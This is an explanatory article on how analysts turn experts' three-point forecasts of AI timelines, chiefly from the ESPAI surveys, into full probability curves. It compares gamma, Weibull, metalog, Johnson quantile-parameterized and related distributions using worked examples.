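# Flexible probability curves for expert forecasts of AI timelines: mixtures, splines and quantile-based distributions

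## What do experts state about AI timelines, and why turn it into a curve?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, such as doing every task a person can do. Researchers usually survey experts and ask each one for several numbers, because a single date would not show how unsure that person is. A respondent might give the milestone a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. Analysts then draw a smooth curve through or near those three points and treat it as the respondent's whole forecast.

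Each respondent supplies three points, and the analyst has to fill in the rest of the curve. Analysts have usually used the gamma distribution, a standard curve whose shape depends on only two numbers, so it can't be made to fit any three points exactly. More flexible curves exist, but whether they do better, and whether the difference still matters after hundreds of forecasts are averaged, depends partly on what the experts stated.

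### Reading a probability curve

Suppose a city is building a metro line. A forecaster gives it a 50% chance of opening within five years, spread evenly over those years, and spreads the other 50% evenly over the following twenty years.

Her cumulative distribution function, or CDF, is the curve that gives, for each date, the probability that the line has opened by then. It is 10% after one year, 50% after five, 75% after fifteen and 100% after twenty-five. A CDF can stay flat but never fall, since a line that has opened by March has also opened by April. The density is the slope of the CDF and shows how the probability is spread over dates. Here it is 10 percentage points a year for the first five years and 2.5 points a year for the next twenty.

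A quantile is the date by which the event has a given probability of having happened. Her 10% quantile is year 1, her 50% quantile (the median) is year 5, and her 90% quantile is year 21. The quantile function Q is the inverse of the CDF F. It turns a probability into a date, so Q(75%) = 15 years means the same as F(15 years) = 75%. An interviewer can therefore name a date and ask for the probability, or name a probability and ask for the date.

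### How ESPAI puts its questions

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, does both. Katja Grace has led four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. In the first round, 352 researchers answered, and their responses led to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents who had published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported its results.

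Two of the milestones concern full automation. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is achieved when machines, without human help, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is achieved when the same holds for every occupation. For both, respondents are asked to judge feasibility and ignore adoption. They put FAOL decades later than HLMI, even though the two milestones look nearly equivalent.

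AI Impacts words every timing question in two ways. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents give a number of years for each of three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years framing, they give the probability for each of several horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years from the date of the survey. AI Impacts randomly assigns half the respondents to each framing, and each person keeps the same framing throughout.

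In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), whose wording the 2023 round kept almost unchanged, respondents who get the HLMI question read the definition, are told to assume that science continues without major disruption, and fill in either three boxes for years or three for percentages. Two optional comment boxes follow. The FAOL block is longer. It first asks about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople, AI researchers and an occupation the respondent expects to be among the last automated, so respondents have already entered fifteen numbers when they reach the question about all occupations.

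In the fixed-years framing, the last date is 40 years away for HLMI and 50 years away for FAOL. Grace and colleagues explain that this mismatch began as a mistake in an earlier round and that they kept it for consistency.

Respondents sometimes make mistakes on these forms. Some entered a calendar year such as 2033 instead of a number of years such as 10, which the analysts could correct. Others gave probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible for a CDF, and for the 2023 survey Grace and colleagues excluded 555 answers from 206 participants for that reason. AI Impacts had tested the questions on people who talked aloud as they answered, so it had some check on how respondents read the wording. There was no comparable check on the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that respondents only entered numbers in text fields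 and never saw the distribution that analysts later fitted to them.

Other surveys use the same format or a similar one. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers that used the same two framings. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) splits the question in two. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, and then gave dates on the assumption that this happens. The experts' median answers were 80% for the first part, and 2039, 2050 and 2065 as the 25%, 50% and 75% dates for the second. Together, these answers again give a few points on a CDF. Multiplying the probabilities gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. These figures are approximate because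 the medians of separate answers need not belong to one person.

### What the respondents typed

Readers of survey reports mostly see the processed curves, but Adamczewski also tabulated the raw answers from 2023. The table below gives the median answers, with the 15th and 85th percentiles in brackets.

| What the respondent filled in | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 (2 to 20) | 40 (10 to 100) |
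| Years until a 50% chance | 20 (7 to 50) | 70 (20 to 200) |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 (15 to 100) | 100 (35 to 500) |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% (0% to 50%) | 0% (0% to 10%) |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% (4% to 75%) | 2% (0% to 30%) |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% (10% to 95%) | 10% (0% to 60%) |

The means are close to useless. The mean answer for the 90% date of HLMI is about 457,000 years. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years, so one such answer in about 220 is enough to produce a mean that large.

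As a convenient test case, suppose that one person, respondent A, gave the first three HLMI medians as answers: 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 50 years. A is a composite, since the researcher who gave the median answer to the 10% question may be far from the median on the 90% question, and possibly nobody gave exactly these three answers. Still, A's numbers are similar in size to the survey's typical answers, and any method for drawing curves should handle them.

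### Reasons to draw a curve

The simplest reason to fit a curve is that people want probabilities for years the experts didn't cover. A government planning fifteen years ahead would want expert A's probability for year 15, but A didn't give one.

Comparing survey rounds raises the same difficulty. The fixed-years questions count from the date of the survey, so HLMI respondents in 2022 gave probabilities for 2032, 2042 and 2062, and those in 2023 gave them for 2033, 2043 and 2063. To find out whether opinion about, say, 2045 changed between the rounds, an analyst needs probabilities that neither group stated. Adamczewski gives this as a simple case in which a full CDF is necessary. Fixed-probabilities answers are easier to compare, because everyone in that group names a 50% date. Grace and colleagues used only that group to test whether the HLMI forecast had changed between 2022 and 2023,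 and found a clear shift (p = .0001).

Combining the two framings is harder without a curve. Half the sample answers in years and half in probabilities, and there is no sensible average of "20 years" and "30%". Once every respondent has a CDF, the analyst can read each curve at the same date and average the probabilities. The 40-year slip causes a smaller problem of the same kind within the fixed-years framing. HLMI and FAOL answers share the 10-year and 20-year dates, but their last dates don't match, which is a problem for an analyst who wants one estimate from both milestones. Adamczewski regards the need to combine framings as the more fundamental objection to working with raw answers. That seems right, because an analyst can still report results when a year is missing, but a single estimate from the whole sample requires everyone's answers to be on the same scale.

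Zhang and colleagues also argue that a full CDF helps in judging forecasts afterwards, because it gives a probability for every date and so the score need not depend on a single deadline. Suppose a forecaster gives a high probability that something will happen by 7 July, and it happens on 14 July. Scored on 7 July alone, the forecast looks bad, though most people would call it nearly right. This is an advantage of the full CDF, but I would not rely on it much for ESPAI-style data, because where the analyst drew the curve between the stated points, the score partly measures the analyst's choices.

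### Reasons to leave the answers alone

Those arguments apply only when an analyst needs something the raw answers cannot provide, which is often not the case. The sentence "the median respondent in the fixed-years framing gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years" requires no curve, so it does not depend on the choice of distribution family. Adamczewski, who built a set of curves for this survey, accepts that for one milestone in one framing it may be better to look at the raw data, because the analyst can then report strictly what respondents answered. He also provides box plots of the six questions, which show the spread of opinion without any fitting.

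Someone who wants a probability for another year but distrusts curves can get a range without fitting one. A CDF never falls, so the stated points limit the probability at every date between them. A's probability for year 15 must lie between 10% and 50%. That range may be enough for a reader who only wants to know whether A thinks the milestone is more likely than not by then, but it is too wide for most other purposes.

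### Three points, infinitely many curves

The three points establish only those limits. Infinitely many curves pass through A's answers, and they can differ a great deal. For example, A's CDF at year 10 is close to 50% if nearly all of the probability between years 5 and 20 falls in year 6, but still near 10% if nearly all of it falls in year 19. Straight lines between the stated points give 23% at year 10.

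A's answers constrain the expected waiting time even less. It could be as low as 15 years, if the probability falls as early as the answers allow (10% at year 0, 40% just after year 5, 40% just after year 20 and 10% just after year 50). It has no upper limit, because A attached no date to the last 10%.

Nobody would seriously propose either extreme for A. Joining A's stated points with straight lines gives a density of 2 percentage points a year up to year 5, about 2.7 points a year from year 5 to year 20, and about 1.3 points a year from year 20 to year 50. This density has a low hump and a gradual decline, and most smooth curves an analyst might try will look similar. The choice of curve probably matters little in the middle of A's forecast and more in the tails, before the first stated point and after the last.

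Respondent B, an invented example, is a harder case. B gives a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 15 years and 90% within 200 years. Perhaps B thinks that current methods have a good chance of succeeding in the next decade or so, but that if they fail, the field will need a discovery that could take a century or more.

| | Respondent A | Respondent B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% date | 5 years | 10 years |
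| 50% date | 20 years | 15 years |
| 90% date | 50 years | 200 years |
| Average density between the 10% and 50% dates | 2.7 points a year | 8 points a year |
| Average density between the 50% and 90% dates | 1.3 points a year | 0.2 points a year |

B's average density drops by a factor of about 37 after the median, compared with a factor of 2 for A. A smooth curve can make that drop in several ways, which correspond to different beliefs. If B expects a second wave of progress late in the next century, the CDF should stay almost flat at 50% for a hundred years and then climb. If B thinks the chance fades gradually after year 15, the CDF might reach 75% by year 50 and then rise slowly to 90%. Joining B's answers with straight lines gives 58% by year 50. All three curves match B's answers exactly but give very different forecasts for the decades after year 15. B could have explained the intended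 shape in the optional comment box, but the fitting uses only the three numbers.

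## Where does a two-parameter family go wrong?

No gamma distribution passes through respondent B's three answers, so an analyst who uses one has to misstate at least one of them. AI Impacts nevertheless fitted a gamma to every respondent's timing answers in the first three ESPAI rounds, and Zhang and colleagues did the same with their 2019 survey. This distorts A's answers less than B's, because A's are already close to a gamma and B's are far from one.

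### The gamma distribution and the least-squares fit

A gamma distribution has two parameters, a shape k and a scale θ (in years). Its density at time t is proportional to t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ), and its CDF, F(t), is the area under that density up to time t.

The scale θ only stretches the time axis, so doubling it doubles every quantile. The shape k determines the form of the curve. When k = 1, the curve is the exponential distribution, in which the chance of the event arriving next year, if it has not arrived yet, never changes. The density starts high and falls when k is below 1, and rises to a single hump before falling when k is above 1. The hump becomes narrower and more symmetrical as k grows.

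For each respondent, the analyst looks for the k and θ that minimise the squared error

S = Σ (pᵢ − F(tᵢ))²

where pᵢ is the probability in one stated point, tᵢ is the date that goes with it, and the sum runs over all three points. The formula is the same for both framings. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* introduced this method to the survey series. Zhang and colleagues took it over and did the search with *optim*, a general-purpose minimiser in the statistics language R. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the "aggregate forecast" is the average of these fitted curves, so any error in a respondent's curve goes into the average too.

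### Two parameters, three points

A respondent who gives 10%, 50% and 90% dates sets three conditions on a curve with only two parameters, k and θ. Because θ scales all dates by the same factor, the ratio of the 50% date to the 10% date depends only on k. Those two dates therefore determine k, then θ, and so the curve's 90% date.

A's 50% date is 4 times the 10% date, which requires k of about 1.5. That puts the 90% date at about 52 years. A said 50, a difference few people would object to.

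B's 50% date is only 1.5 times the 10% date. Matching both requires k of about 11.6 and θ of about 1.3 years, which gives a narrow hump with a 90% date of about 21 years, whereas B gave 200. On this curve, the probability that the milestone is still to come at year 200 is less than 1 in 10⁴⁵, while B put it at 1 in 10.

The analyst could match a different pair of B's points instead:

| Gamma curve for B | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 200 | Squared error |
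|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's own answers | 10% | 50% | 90% | |
| Through the 10% and 50% points | 10% | 50% | almost exactly 100% | 0.01 |
| Through the 10% and 90% points | 10% | 15% | 90% | 0.12 |
| Through the 50% and 90% points | 45% | 50% | 90% | 0.12 |

All three curves are bad, but the first is far better than the other two by the measure analysts have used. It is the least-squares fit for B.

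### Why squared error gives up an end point

A CDF cannot exceed 100%, so a fitted curve that overshoots a stated 90% adds at most (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 to the squared error, whether its value there is 99.9% or 99.9999999%. The same limit applies to a curve that undershoots a stated 10%. A miss at the 50% point can add up to 0.25. When three answers conflict, a large miss at one of the ends can therefore add much less error than a large miss in the middle. Once the curve is flat at 100%, small changes to k and θ barely alter the error there, so a program that improves the fit in small steps is unlikely to correct the overshoot.

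Adamczewski found this pattern in the real 2023 responses. He ranked the gamma fits from the fixed-probabilities framing from best to worst and plotted nine from the worse half. The median fit was acceptable. Further down the ranking, the curves increasingly matched two points well at the expense of the third, and the worst-fitted point was always the 10% or the 90% one. One curve, at about the 84th percentile, implied odds at the respondent's 10% date that were wrong by a factor of 13. In two still worse cases, the curve went exactly through two points regardless of where the third lay.

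In one of those two cases, the respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave just over 99.98%. The difference is about 10 percentage points, but the odds rise from 9 to 1 to roughly 7,000 to 1, a factor of 777. Adamczewski notes that the same factor would turn a 50% chance into more than 99.8%. He judges informally that squared error produces extremely poor fits for more than 15% of responses, and he saw similar problems in the fixed-years answers. The pooled forecast hardly changes when he replaces the gamma, so the errors mostly affect individual forecasts.

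His first remedy is to keep the gamma and change the measure of error to log loss:

L = −Σ [pᵢ ln F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − F(tᵢ))]

Each term in the log loss is smallest when F(tᵢ) equals pᵢ, as with squared error, but the two losses differ near 0% and 100%. If a respondent leaves a 10% chance that the event happens after a given date, and the curve puts that chance close to zero, ln(1 − F) approaches minus infinity and the loss grows without limit. A curve that gives 99.98% where the respondent said 90% has almost the same squared error as one that gives 60% where the respondent said 50%. Its log loss, measured from the value for a perfect match, is more than 25 times as large.

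When Adamczewski refitted the gammas with log loss, which he calls the appropriate measure for this kind of data, the extreme odds ratios disappeared and the fits that were already decent changed little. Log loss is certainly safer in the tails, but a gamma still has only two parameters, k and θ, and it fits B's answers poorly. The choice of loss determines where the large errors fall. The gamma with the lowest log loss gives B about 25% at year 10, 32% at year 15 and 91% at year 200. This restores the long tail but moves B's median from 15 years to about 36. An analyst who mainly wanted to know when B thinks the milestone becomes more likely than not would be better off with the least-squares curve, despite its absurd tail.

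### Would a different standard family help?

The Weibull distribution, which engineers often use for component lifetimes, also has two parameters. Its CDF is 1 − exp(−(t/θ)^k). It has the same limitation as the gamma, though it fits slightly different sets of answers. The table below fixes the 10% and 50% dates and shows the 90% date that results for each family.

| Stated dates for 10%, 50% and 90% | 90% date, gamma | 90% date, Weibull |
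|---|---|---|
| Respondent A: 5, 20 and 50 years | 52 years | 48 years |
| Median FAOL answers: 40, 70 and 100 years | 112 years | 100 years |
| Respondent B: 10, 15 and 200 years | 21 years | 19 years |

The Weibull happens to suit the median FAOL answers almost perfectly and does even worse than the gamma on B.

Fitting a three-parameter family to three points gives three equations in three unknowns, but these may have no solution. The generalised gamma is one such family. It adds a power c to the ordinary gamma, so that (t/θ)^c, rather than t/θ, follows a gamma curve with shape k. Setting c = 1 gives the ordinary gamma, and setting k = 1 gives the Weibull. After extensive trials, Adamczewski concluded that the generalised gamma still could not fit three arbitrary points, but he had no proof and asked readers to send one.

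A short argument shows that he was right. In any gamma distribution, the ratio of the 90% date to the median is smaller than the ratio of the median to the 10% date, because the logarithm of a gamma-distributed time always has a longer tail below its median than above it. The power c rescales all the logarithms by the same factor, so a positive c cannot reverse that order. A's answers satisfy the condition, with ratios of 2.5 and 4, but B's, with ratios of 13.3 and 1.5, do not. An ordinary forecast of 10, 20 and 50 years also fails it.

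Some versions of the family also allow a negative c, which reverses the order and lets them match the 10, 20 and 50 answer. They still cannot match B, because the logarithm of the upper ratio can be at most about 2.7 times that of the lower one, and B's is 6.4 times. So the extra parameter lets an analyst match more answers exactly, but not all valid ones.

### Reasons to impose a family anyway

An exact match to an expert's answers is not always worth having. Adamczewski himself accepts that an analyst may override them if there is a strong theoretical reason for a particular shape. His example is a quantity that experts think of, or should think of, as the sum of many small independent contributions. The analyst could then impose a normal distribution even if the answers contradict it.

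The gamma does have a theoretical rationale of this kind. When k is a whole number, it describes the total wait for k steps that must happen in sequence, each arriving at the same constant rate, with an average wait of θ years. Someone who thought that HLMI needed three more discoveries in sequence, each equally hard to predict, would have a decent reason to use a gamma with k = 3. But the fits are hard to interpret this way. B's least-squares curve would imply about twelve successive discoveries at an average of 1.3 years each, and nothing in B's answers suggests that.

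The people who chose the gamma didn't argue for it on these grounds either. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* describes the fit in a figure caption and a statistical note but gives no reason for choosing that family. AI Impacts used the same fit in 2022, and in 2023 Grace and colleagues described it only as a way to approximate each participant's distribution. Zhang and colleagues cite the 2016 survey as their precedent. The only property of the gamma they discuss is a drawback, that the curve must eventually reach 100% even if the respondent thinks the milestone may never arrive. In her FAQ for AI Impacts, Grace defends the sampling and question design at length, but not the choice of curve. Adamczewski also found no justification in the earlier analyses and knows of no strong argument for any particular family here.

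Convenience probably explains the choice of a gamma distribution. It covers only future dates, allows a long right tail and is available in any statistics package. Those are fair reasons to consider it, but other families have the same properties. The University of Nottingham's online tool for eliciting expert judgments offers the gamma as one of six families and can select the best-fitting one automatically.

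A more practical argument for keeping the same curve is that it makes survey rounds easier to compare. AI Impacts barely changes its questions between rounds, so it makes sense to want the analysis to stay stable too. The 50% date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. In the latest round, which AI Impacts fielded in December 2024 and published in September 2026, it was 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. If analysts changed the curve partway through such a series, readers could mistake the effect of the new curve for a change of mind among researchers.

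That is a good reason to treat every round alike, but it doesn't favour the gamma distribution, because analysts can refit the old answers. Zhang and colleagues refitted the 2016 data when they adopted a new way of combining forecasts. Grace and colleagues also revised the 2022 survey's date from 2059 to 2060 after small changes to their code and data cleaning.

A stronger argument for two-parameter families is that people who type three numbers into a form may not mean them very precisely. In the 2023 round, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of two framings of the question. The 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities framing and 34 years away in the fixed-years framing. If the wording of a question can double the answer, a curve that passes exactly through every stated point may be reproducing noise, and a stiffer curve might come closer to what the respondent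 would say on reflection.

Tidwell's doctoral dissertation, *Evaluating Methods for Modeling and Aggregating Continuous Distributions of Forecaster Belief* (2017), compared ways of turning a few judgments about the timing of an event into a full probability curve. Gamma curves inevitably fitted those judgments more closely than exponential curves did, because they have one more parameter. But the exponential curves gave more accurate forecasts, which Tidwell attributes to the more flexible gamma curves overfitting. For individual forecasters, least-squares fitting was among the most accurate methods, which is weak evidence in favour of squared error.

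This is the best empirical support for a restrictive family, but it is hard to use in defence of the gamma, which lost the comparison. Tidwell also judged forecasts by actual outcomes, whereas a survey like ESPAI is meant to report what researchers believe. A curve can make a forecast more accurate while misreporting the forecaster's beliefs. He warns, too, that when an event occurs long after the last date a forecaster considered, the modelled forecast depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

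In its worst cases, the least-squares gamma reproduces two of the expert's three answers exactly and lets those two determine the third. If each answer were slightly off, smoothing would spread the error over all three. Experts' other answers may also be a poor guide to a missing one. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) used 6,864 expert estimates from 49 studies and found that neither of the distributions it tried could effectively predict a quantile removed from an expert's answers.

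## How can a distribution be defined by the stated points themselves?

An analyst who wants to keep all three of a respondent's answers needs a curve built to pass through them. Decision analysts have the same task when they ask an expert for the 10%, 50% and 90% values of some quantity, such as the oil in an undeveloped field. They often fit a familiar curve that misses at least one answer, and Hadlock, in *Quantile-parameterized methods for quantifying uncertainty in decision analysis*, notes that this also reduces trust in the analysis to some extent.

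Thomas Keelin and Bradford Powley proposed an alternative in *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions* (2011). The parameters of a quantile-parameterized distribution are the stated points, or numbers computed directly from them. *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin, 2025) reviews the several families that now exist. They all match A's answers. B's answers are harder to match, and one of the most popular families fails to match them in its simplest form.

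### Why start from the quantile function?

These families start from a formula for the quantile function Q(p), because it has fewer conditions to meet than a CDF. A smooth quantile function only has to rise as p rises. The sum of two such functions also rises, so it is a valid quantile function. A CDF must never fall, and it must also start at 0% and end at 100%. The sum of two CDFs ends at 200%, so it is not a CDF.

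Applying any increasing function to the result also gives a valid quantile function. Perepolkin and colleagues list these rules and credit them to Gilchrist. For timelines, the most useful increasing function is the exponential, because its output is always positive. If M(p) is a quantile function for the logarithm of the time until an event, then exp(M(p)) is a quantile function for the time itself, and it never puts the event in the past. The lognormal distribution comes from the normal in this way.

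The arithmetic is also easier if Q(p) is a sum of fixed functions of p, each multiplied by an unknown coefficient. Each stated point supplies p and Q(p), so it gives one linear equation in the coefficients. Three points give three equations, which can be solved by hand. With a gamma distribution, the unknown k and θ are inside an integral, and a computer has to search for them.

However, going from a date to a probability takes more work. To find A's probability for year 15, the analyst has to solve Q(p) = 15, usually numerically, which takes a computer almost no time.

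### The metalog

The best-known family of this kind is the metalog, which Keelin (2016), in *The Metalog Distributions*, built from the logistic distribution. The logistic quantile function is

Q(p) = μ + s · logit(p), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. It is −2.197 at 10%, 0 at 50% and 2.197 at 90%. The parameter μ is the median and s sets the spread. Like the gamma, the curve has only these two parameters, so it usually cannot pass exactly through three stated points.

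Keelin let μ and s change with p. He replaced each with a polynomial in (p − 0.5), which gives

M(p) = a₁ + a₂ · logit(p) + a₃ · (p − 0.5) · logit(p) + a₄ · (p − 0.5) + …

The analyst can stop after any number of terms. The first two alone give the logistic distribution. *Keelin (MetaLog) distribution*, a page in the documentation for the modelling program Analytica, explains that the third term adjusts the skewness (how lopsided the curve is) and the fourth adds control over the weight of the tails. According to Perepolkin and colleagues, 10 to 15 terms are enough for almost any shape, but three answers from a respondent can determine only three coefficients.

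If an analyst applied this formula directly to A's dates, the curve would pass through all three points but would also put about 4% of the probability before the date of the survey. The log metalog avoids this. It uses M(p) for the logarithm of the time since some lower bound L:

Q(p) = L + exp(M(p)).

ESPAI respondents count years from the survey, so L = 0 is the natural choice. A's answers of 5, 20 and 50 years then give three equations:

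- ln 5 = a₁ − 2.197 a₂ + 0.879 a₃
- ln 20 = a₁
- ln 50 = a₁ + 2.197 a₂ + 0.879 a₃

The second equation gives a₁ = 2.996. Subtracting the first equation from the third gives ln 10 = 4.394 a₂, so a₂ = 0.524. Adding the first and third gives a₃ = −0.267. The negative sign means that, on the logarithmic scale, A's dates are more spread out below the median than above it.

The curve passes exactly through A's three answers. It reaches 25% at about 10.5 years, 37% at 15 years and 75% at about 33 years.

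### When a metalog is not a distribution

Solving the equations always produces three coefficients, but the resulting Q(p) may decrease over some range of p, in which case it is not a quantile function. Analysts call a set of coefficients feasible if Q(p) rises everywhere.

For three terms, the slope of M(p) is

[a₂ + a₃ · h(p)] / [p(1 − p)], where h(p) = (p − 0.5) + p(1 − p) · logit(p).

The denominator is always positive, so the slope has the same sign as a₂ + a₃ · h(p). The function h is zero at the median, rises to a peak of about 0.600 near p = 92%, and then falls to 0.5 as p approaches 100%. Below the median it takes the same values with a minus sign. The slope therefore stays positive for every p only if a₂ is positive and a₃ / a₂ lies between −1.667 and 1.667, since 1 / 0.600 is about 1.667. Taking the exponential doesn't change this condition, because the exponential is an increasing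 function.

A's ratio is −0.51, well within the limits. B's answers of 10, 15 and 200 years give a₁ = 2.708, a₂ = 0.682 and a₃ = 1.243, so the ratio is 1.82 and the curve is infeasible. The curve falls as p rises from 1.6% to 17.5%. The 5% date is about 10.5 years and the 10% date is 10 years, so the milestone would be more likely to have happened by the earlier date than by the later one.

For answers at 10%, 50% and 90%, the analyst can check feasibility without solving any equations. The logarithm of the ratio of the 90% date to the median and the logarithm of the ratio of the median to the 10% date must be within a factor of about five of each other. The corresponding limit for the generalised gamma was about 2.7, so the log metalog can match many more answers, but not B's, whose factor is 6.4. A median of 17 years instead of 15 would have made B's curve feasible.

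Raising the lower bound from 0 to 4 years would also work, but the curve would then give the milestone no chance of arriving in the next four years, which B never claimed.

Adding a fourth term can also fix the invalid curve. With four coefficients and three points, one coefficient is free, and any a₄ between about −0.7 and −7 gives a rising curve through all of B's answers. Those answers don't determine which value the analyst should pick, and the choice can move B's 75% date from about 43 years to about 31.

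When a fit is infeasible, Analytica by default issues a warning and returns no distribution, but users can override this and draw random dates from the curve anyway. Its documentation describes such samples as usually pretty good, even though the density is negative in places. Analytica also forces the left end of the curve to head left and the right end to head right, which makes many infeasible fits feasible. This wouldn't fix B's three-term fit, because both ends already head in the correct directions and the curve falls between them.

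### A curve for any three dates

Christopher Hadlock and Eric Bickel designed the Johnson quantile-parameterized distribution, or J-QPD, to avoid this problem. In *Johnson Quantile-Parameterized Distributions* (2017), they adapted a family of curves that Norman Johnson had created by transforming the normal distribution. The semi-bounded version has a lower bound but no upper bound, which suits timelines.

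Write x₁₀, x₅₀ and x₉₀ for the three stated dates, and set the lower bound at 0. Let d₁ = ln(x₅₀ / x₁₀) and d₂ = ln(x₉₀ / x₅₀) be the two gaps on the logarithmic scale, and let m be the smaller of them. Let z(p) be the quantile function of the standard normal distribution, which is −1.282 at 10%, 0 at 50% and 1.282 at 90%, and let c = 1.282. Then

Q(p) = θ · exp( λ · sinh( arsinh(δ · z(p)) + n · arsinh(δ · c) ) )

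with

- δ = sinh( arcosh( (d₁ + d₂) / 2m ) ) / c
- λ = m / (δ · c)
- n = 1 and θ = x₁₀ if d₂ is the larger gap
- n = −1 and θ = x₉₀ if d₁ is the larger gap

The hyperbolic sine, sinh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ) / 2, is nearly a straight line around zero and grows exponentially further out. The functions arsinh and arcosh are the inverses of sinh and the hyperbolic cosine, cosh. If the two gaps are equal, the formula reduces to a lognormal. If the lower bound is not 0, the analyst subtracts it from every date first and adds it back at the end.

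| | Respondent A | Respondent B |
|---|---|---|
| d₁, d₂ | 1.386, 0.916 | 0.405, 2.590 |
| n | −1 | 1 |
| θ | 50 | 10 |
| δ | 0.594 | 2.775 |
| λ | 1.204 | 0.114 |

With B's numbers, the two arsinh terms cancel at p = 10%, so the exponential equals 1 and the date is θ = 10 years. At 50%, the first arsinh term is zero, and the second alone raises the logarithm of the date by the smaller gap, 0.405, from its value at 10%, which gives 15 years. At 90%, the two terms are equal, so the argument of sinh is twice its value at the median. With the chosen δ, this raises the logarithm by d₁ + d₂ from its value at 10%, which gives 200 years.

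The only step that could fail is the arcosh function, which needs an input of at least 1. This condition always holds because the sum of two positive gaps is at least twice the smaller one. The remaining steps apply a series of increasing functions with positive multipliers, so Q(p) rises with p for any three positive dates in increasing order. Hadlock calls the system "maximally-feasible" for this reason.

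But a curve can match every answer and still not be believable. B's J-QPD reaches 10% at year 10, 20% at about year 10.5, 30% at year 11.1, 40% at year 12.2 and 50% at year 15. It is only at about 0.15% by year 9, so nearly all of the 10% chance that B gave to the first decade falls in the decade's last year. B might object to that as strongly as to the gamma's short tail. The later part of the curve looks more reasonable, reaching about 74% by year 50.

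For less extreme answers, switching to the J-QPD changes little. Hadlock and Bickel report that the semi-bounded version can match a lognormal exactly and closely approximate a gamma or Weibull. Respondent A, whose answers were already close to a gamma, gets nearly the same curve as before.

An analyst who also wants an upper bound, for instance to end the forecast at a fixed date, can use the fully bounded J-QPD. In *JQPN Cowlick*, notes on adding the curve to Analytica, Lchrisman shows that its density goes to infinity at the bounds, a flaw the semi-bounded version does not share. The spike is often too thin to see, but in bad cases the CDF rises almost vertically at the last possible date.

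### Answers at uneven probabilities

The doubling step in the J-QPD works because 10% and 90% lie equally far from the median on the normal scale. It would also work with 25% and 75%, or with 5% and 95%. Fixed-probabilities answers always have this symmetry, because the survey designers choose the probabilities.

The J-QPD formula requires the middle probability to be 50% and the outer two to be equally far from 50%. Fixed-years answers almost never meet this requirement. For example, the median HLMI answers in that framing were 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, used the J-QPD only for fixed-probabilities answers, after trying a metalog.

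The metalog does not require symmetry. For those three HLMI answers, the equations give a₁ = 3.689, a₂ = 1.005 and a₃ = 0.936, which is feasible because the ratio a₃/a₂ is 0.93. But the metalog requires probabilities strictly between 0% and 100%, because the logit is infinite at both ends. The median answer for FAOL within 10 years was 0%, so the analyst would have to alter or drop many real answers before fitting.

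Adamczewski said he knew of no three-parameter family that could match three arbitrary points. The semi-bounded J-QPD is such a family for fixed-probabilities answers. Once the lower bound is set to 0 and the probabilities to 10%, 50% and 90%, its only parameters are the three dates, which can be any increasing positive values. The J-QPD doesn't apply to the fixed-years half of the survey, and the three-term metalog fails for some of those answers.

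An older and simpler curve fills the gap. Myerson proposed it in 2005 as a generalisation of the lognormal. With β = (x₉₀ − x₅₀) / (x₅₀ − x₁₀) and κ(p) = z(p) / z(90%), its quantile function is

Q(p) = x₅₀ + (x₉₀ − x₅₀) · (β^κ(p) − 1) / (β − 1).

At the three stated probabilities, κ is −1, 0 and 1, so the curve passes through the three dates. When β = 1, the curve is a normal distribution. Otherwise it has an end point that the analyst can't choose, because the stated dates determine it. For A, β is 2 and the curve starts ten years before the survey. For B, β is 37 and the curve starts about 9.86 years after the survey, so the first 10% of B's probability falls within about seven weeks.

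Perepolkin and colleagues describe variants that replace the normal quantile function with another symmetrical one. Using the logit gives a curve with slightly heavier tails, which *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) writes as a shifted log-logistic distribution:

Q(p) = μ + (σ / γ) · [ (p / (1 − p))^γ − 1 ].

This form can match any three points, however unevenly they are spaced. The ratio of the later gap between dates to the earlier gap depends only on γ. As γ goes from very negative to very positive values, that ratio runs continuously from zero to infinity, so some γ matches the ratio of the respondent's gaps. Then σ stretches the curve and μ shifts it to fit the stated dates. To keep every date positive, the analyst can apply the formula to the logarithms of the dates.

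For the three median HLMI answers, this gives γ of about 0.43. So a three-parameter family also exists for fixed-years answers, provided that the stated probabilities rise and none is 0% or 100%. With uneven probabilities, a computer generally has to search for γ. Perepolkin and colleagues name the metalog as the only option for such answers, but they consider only distributions with an explicit formula in terms of the stated points.

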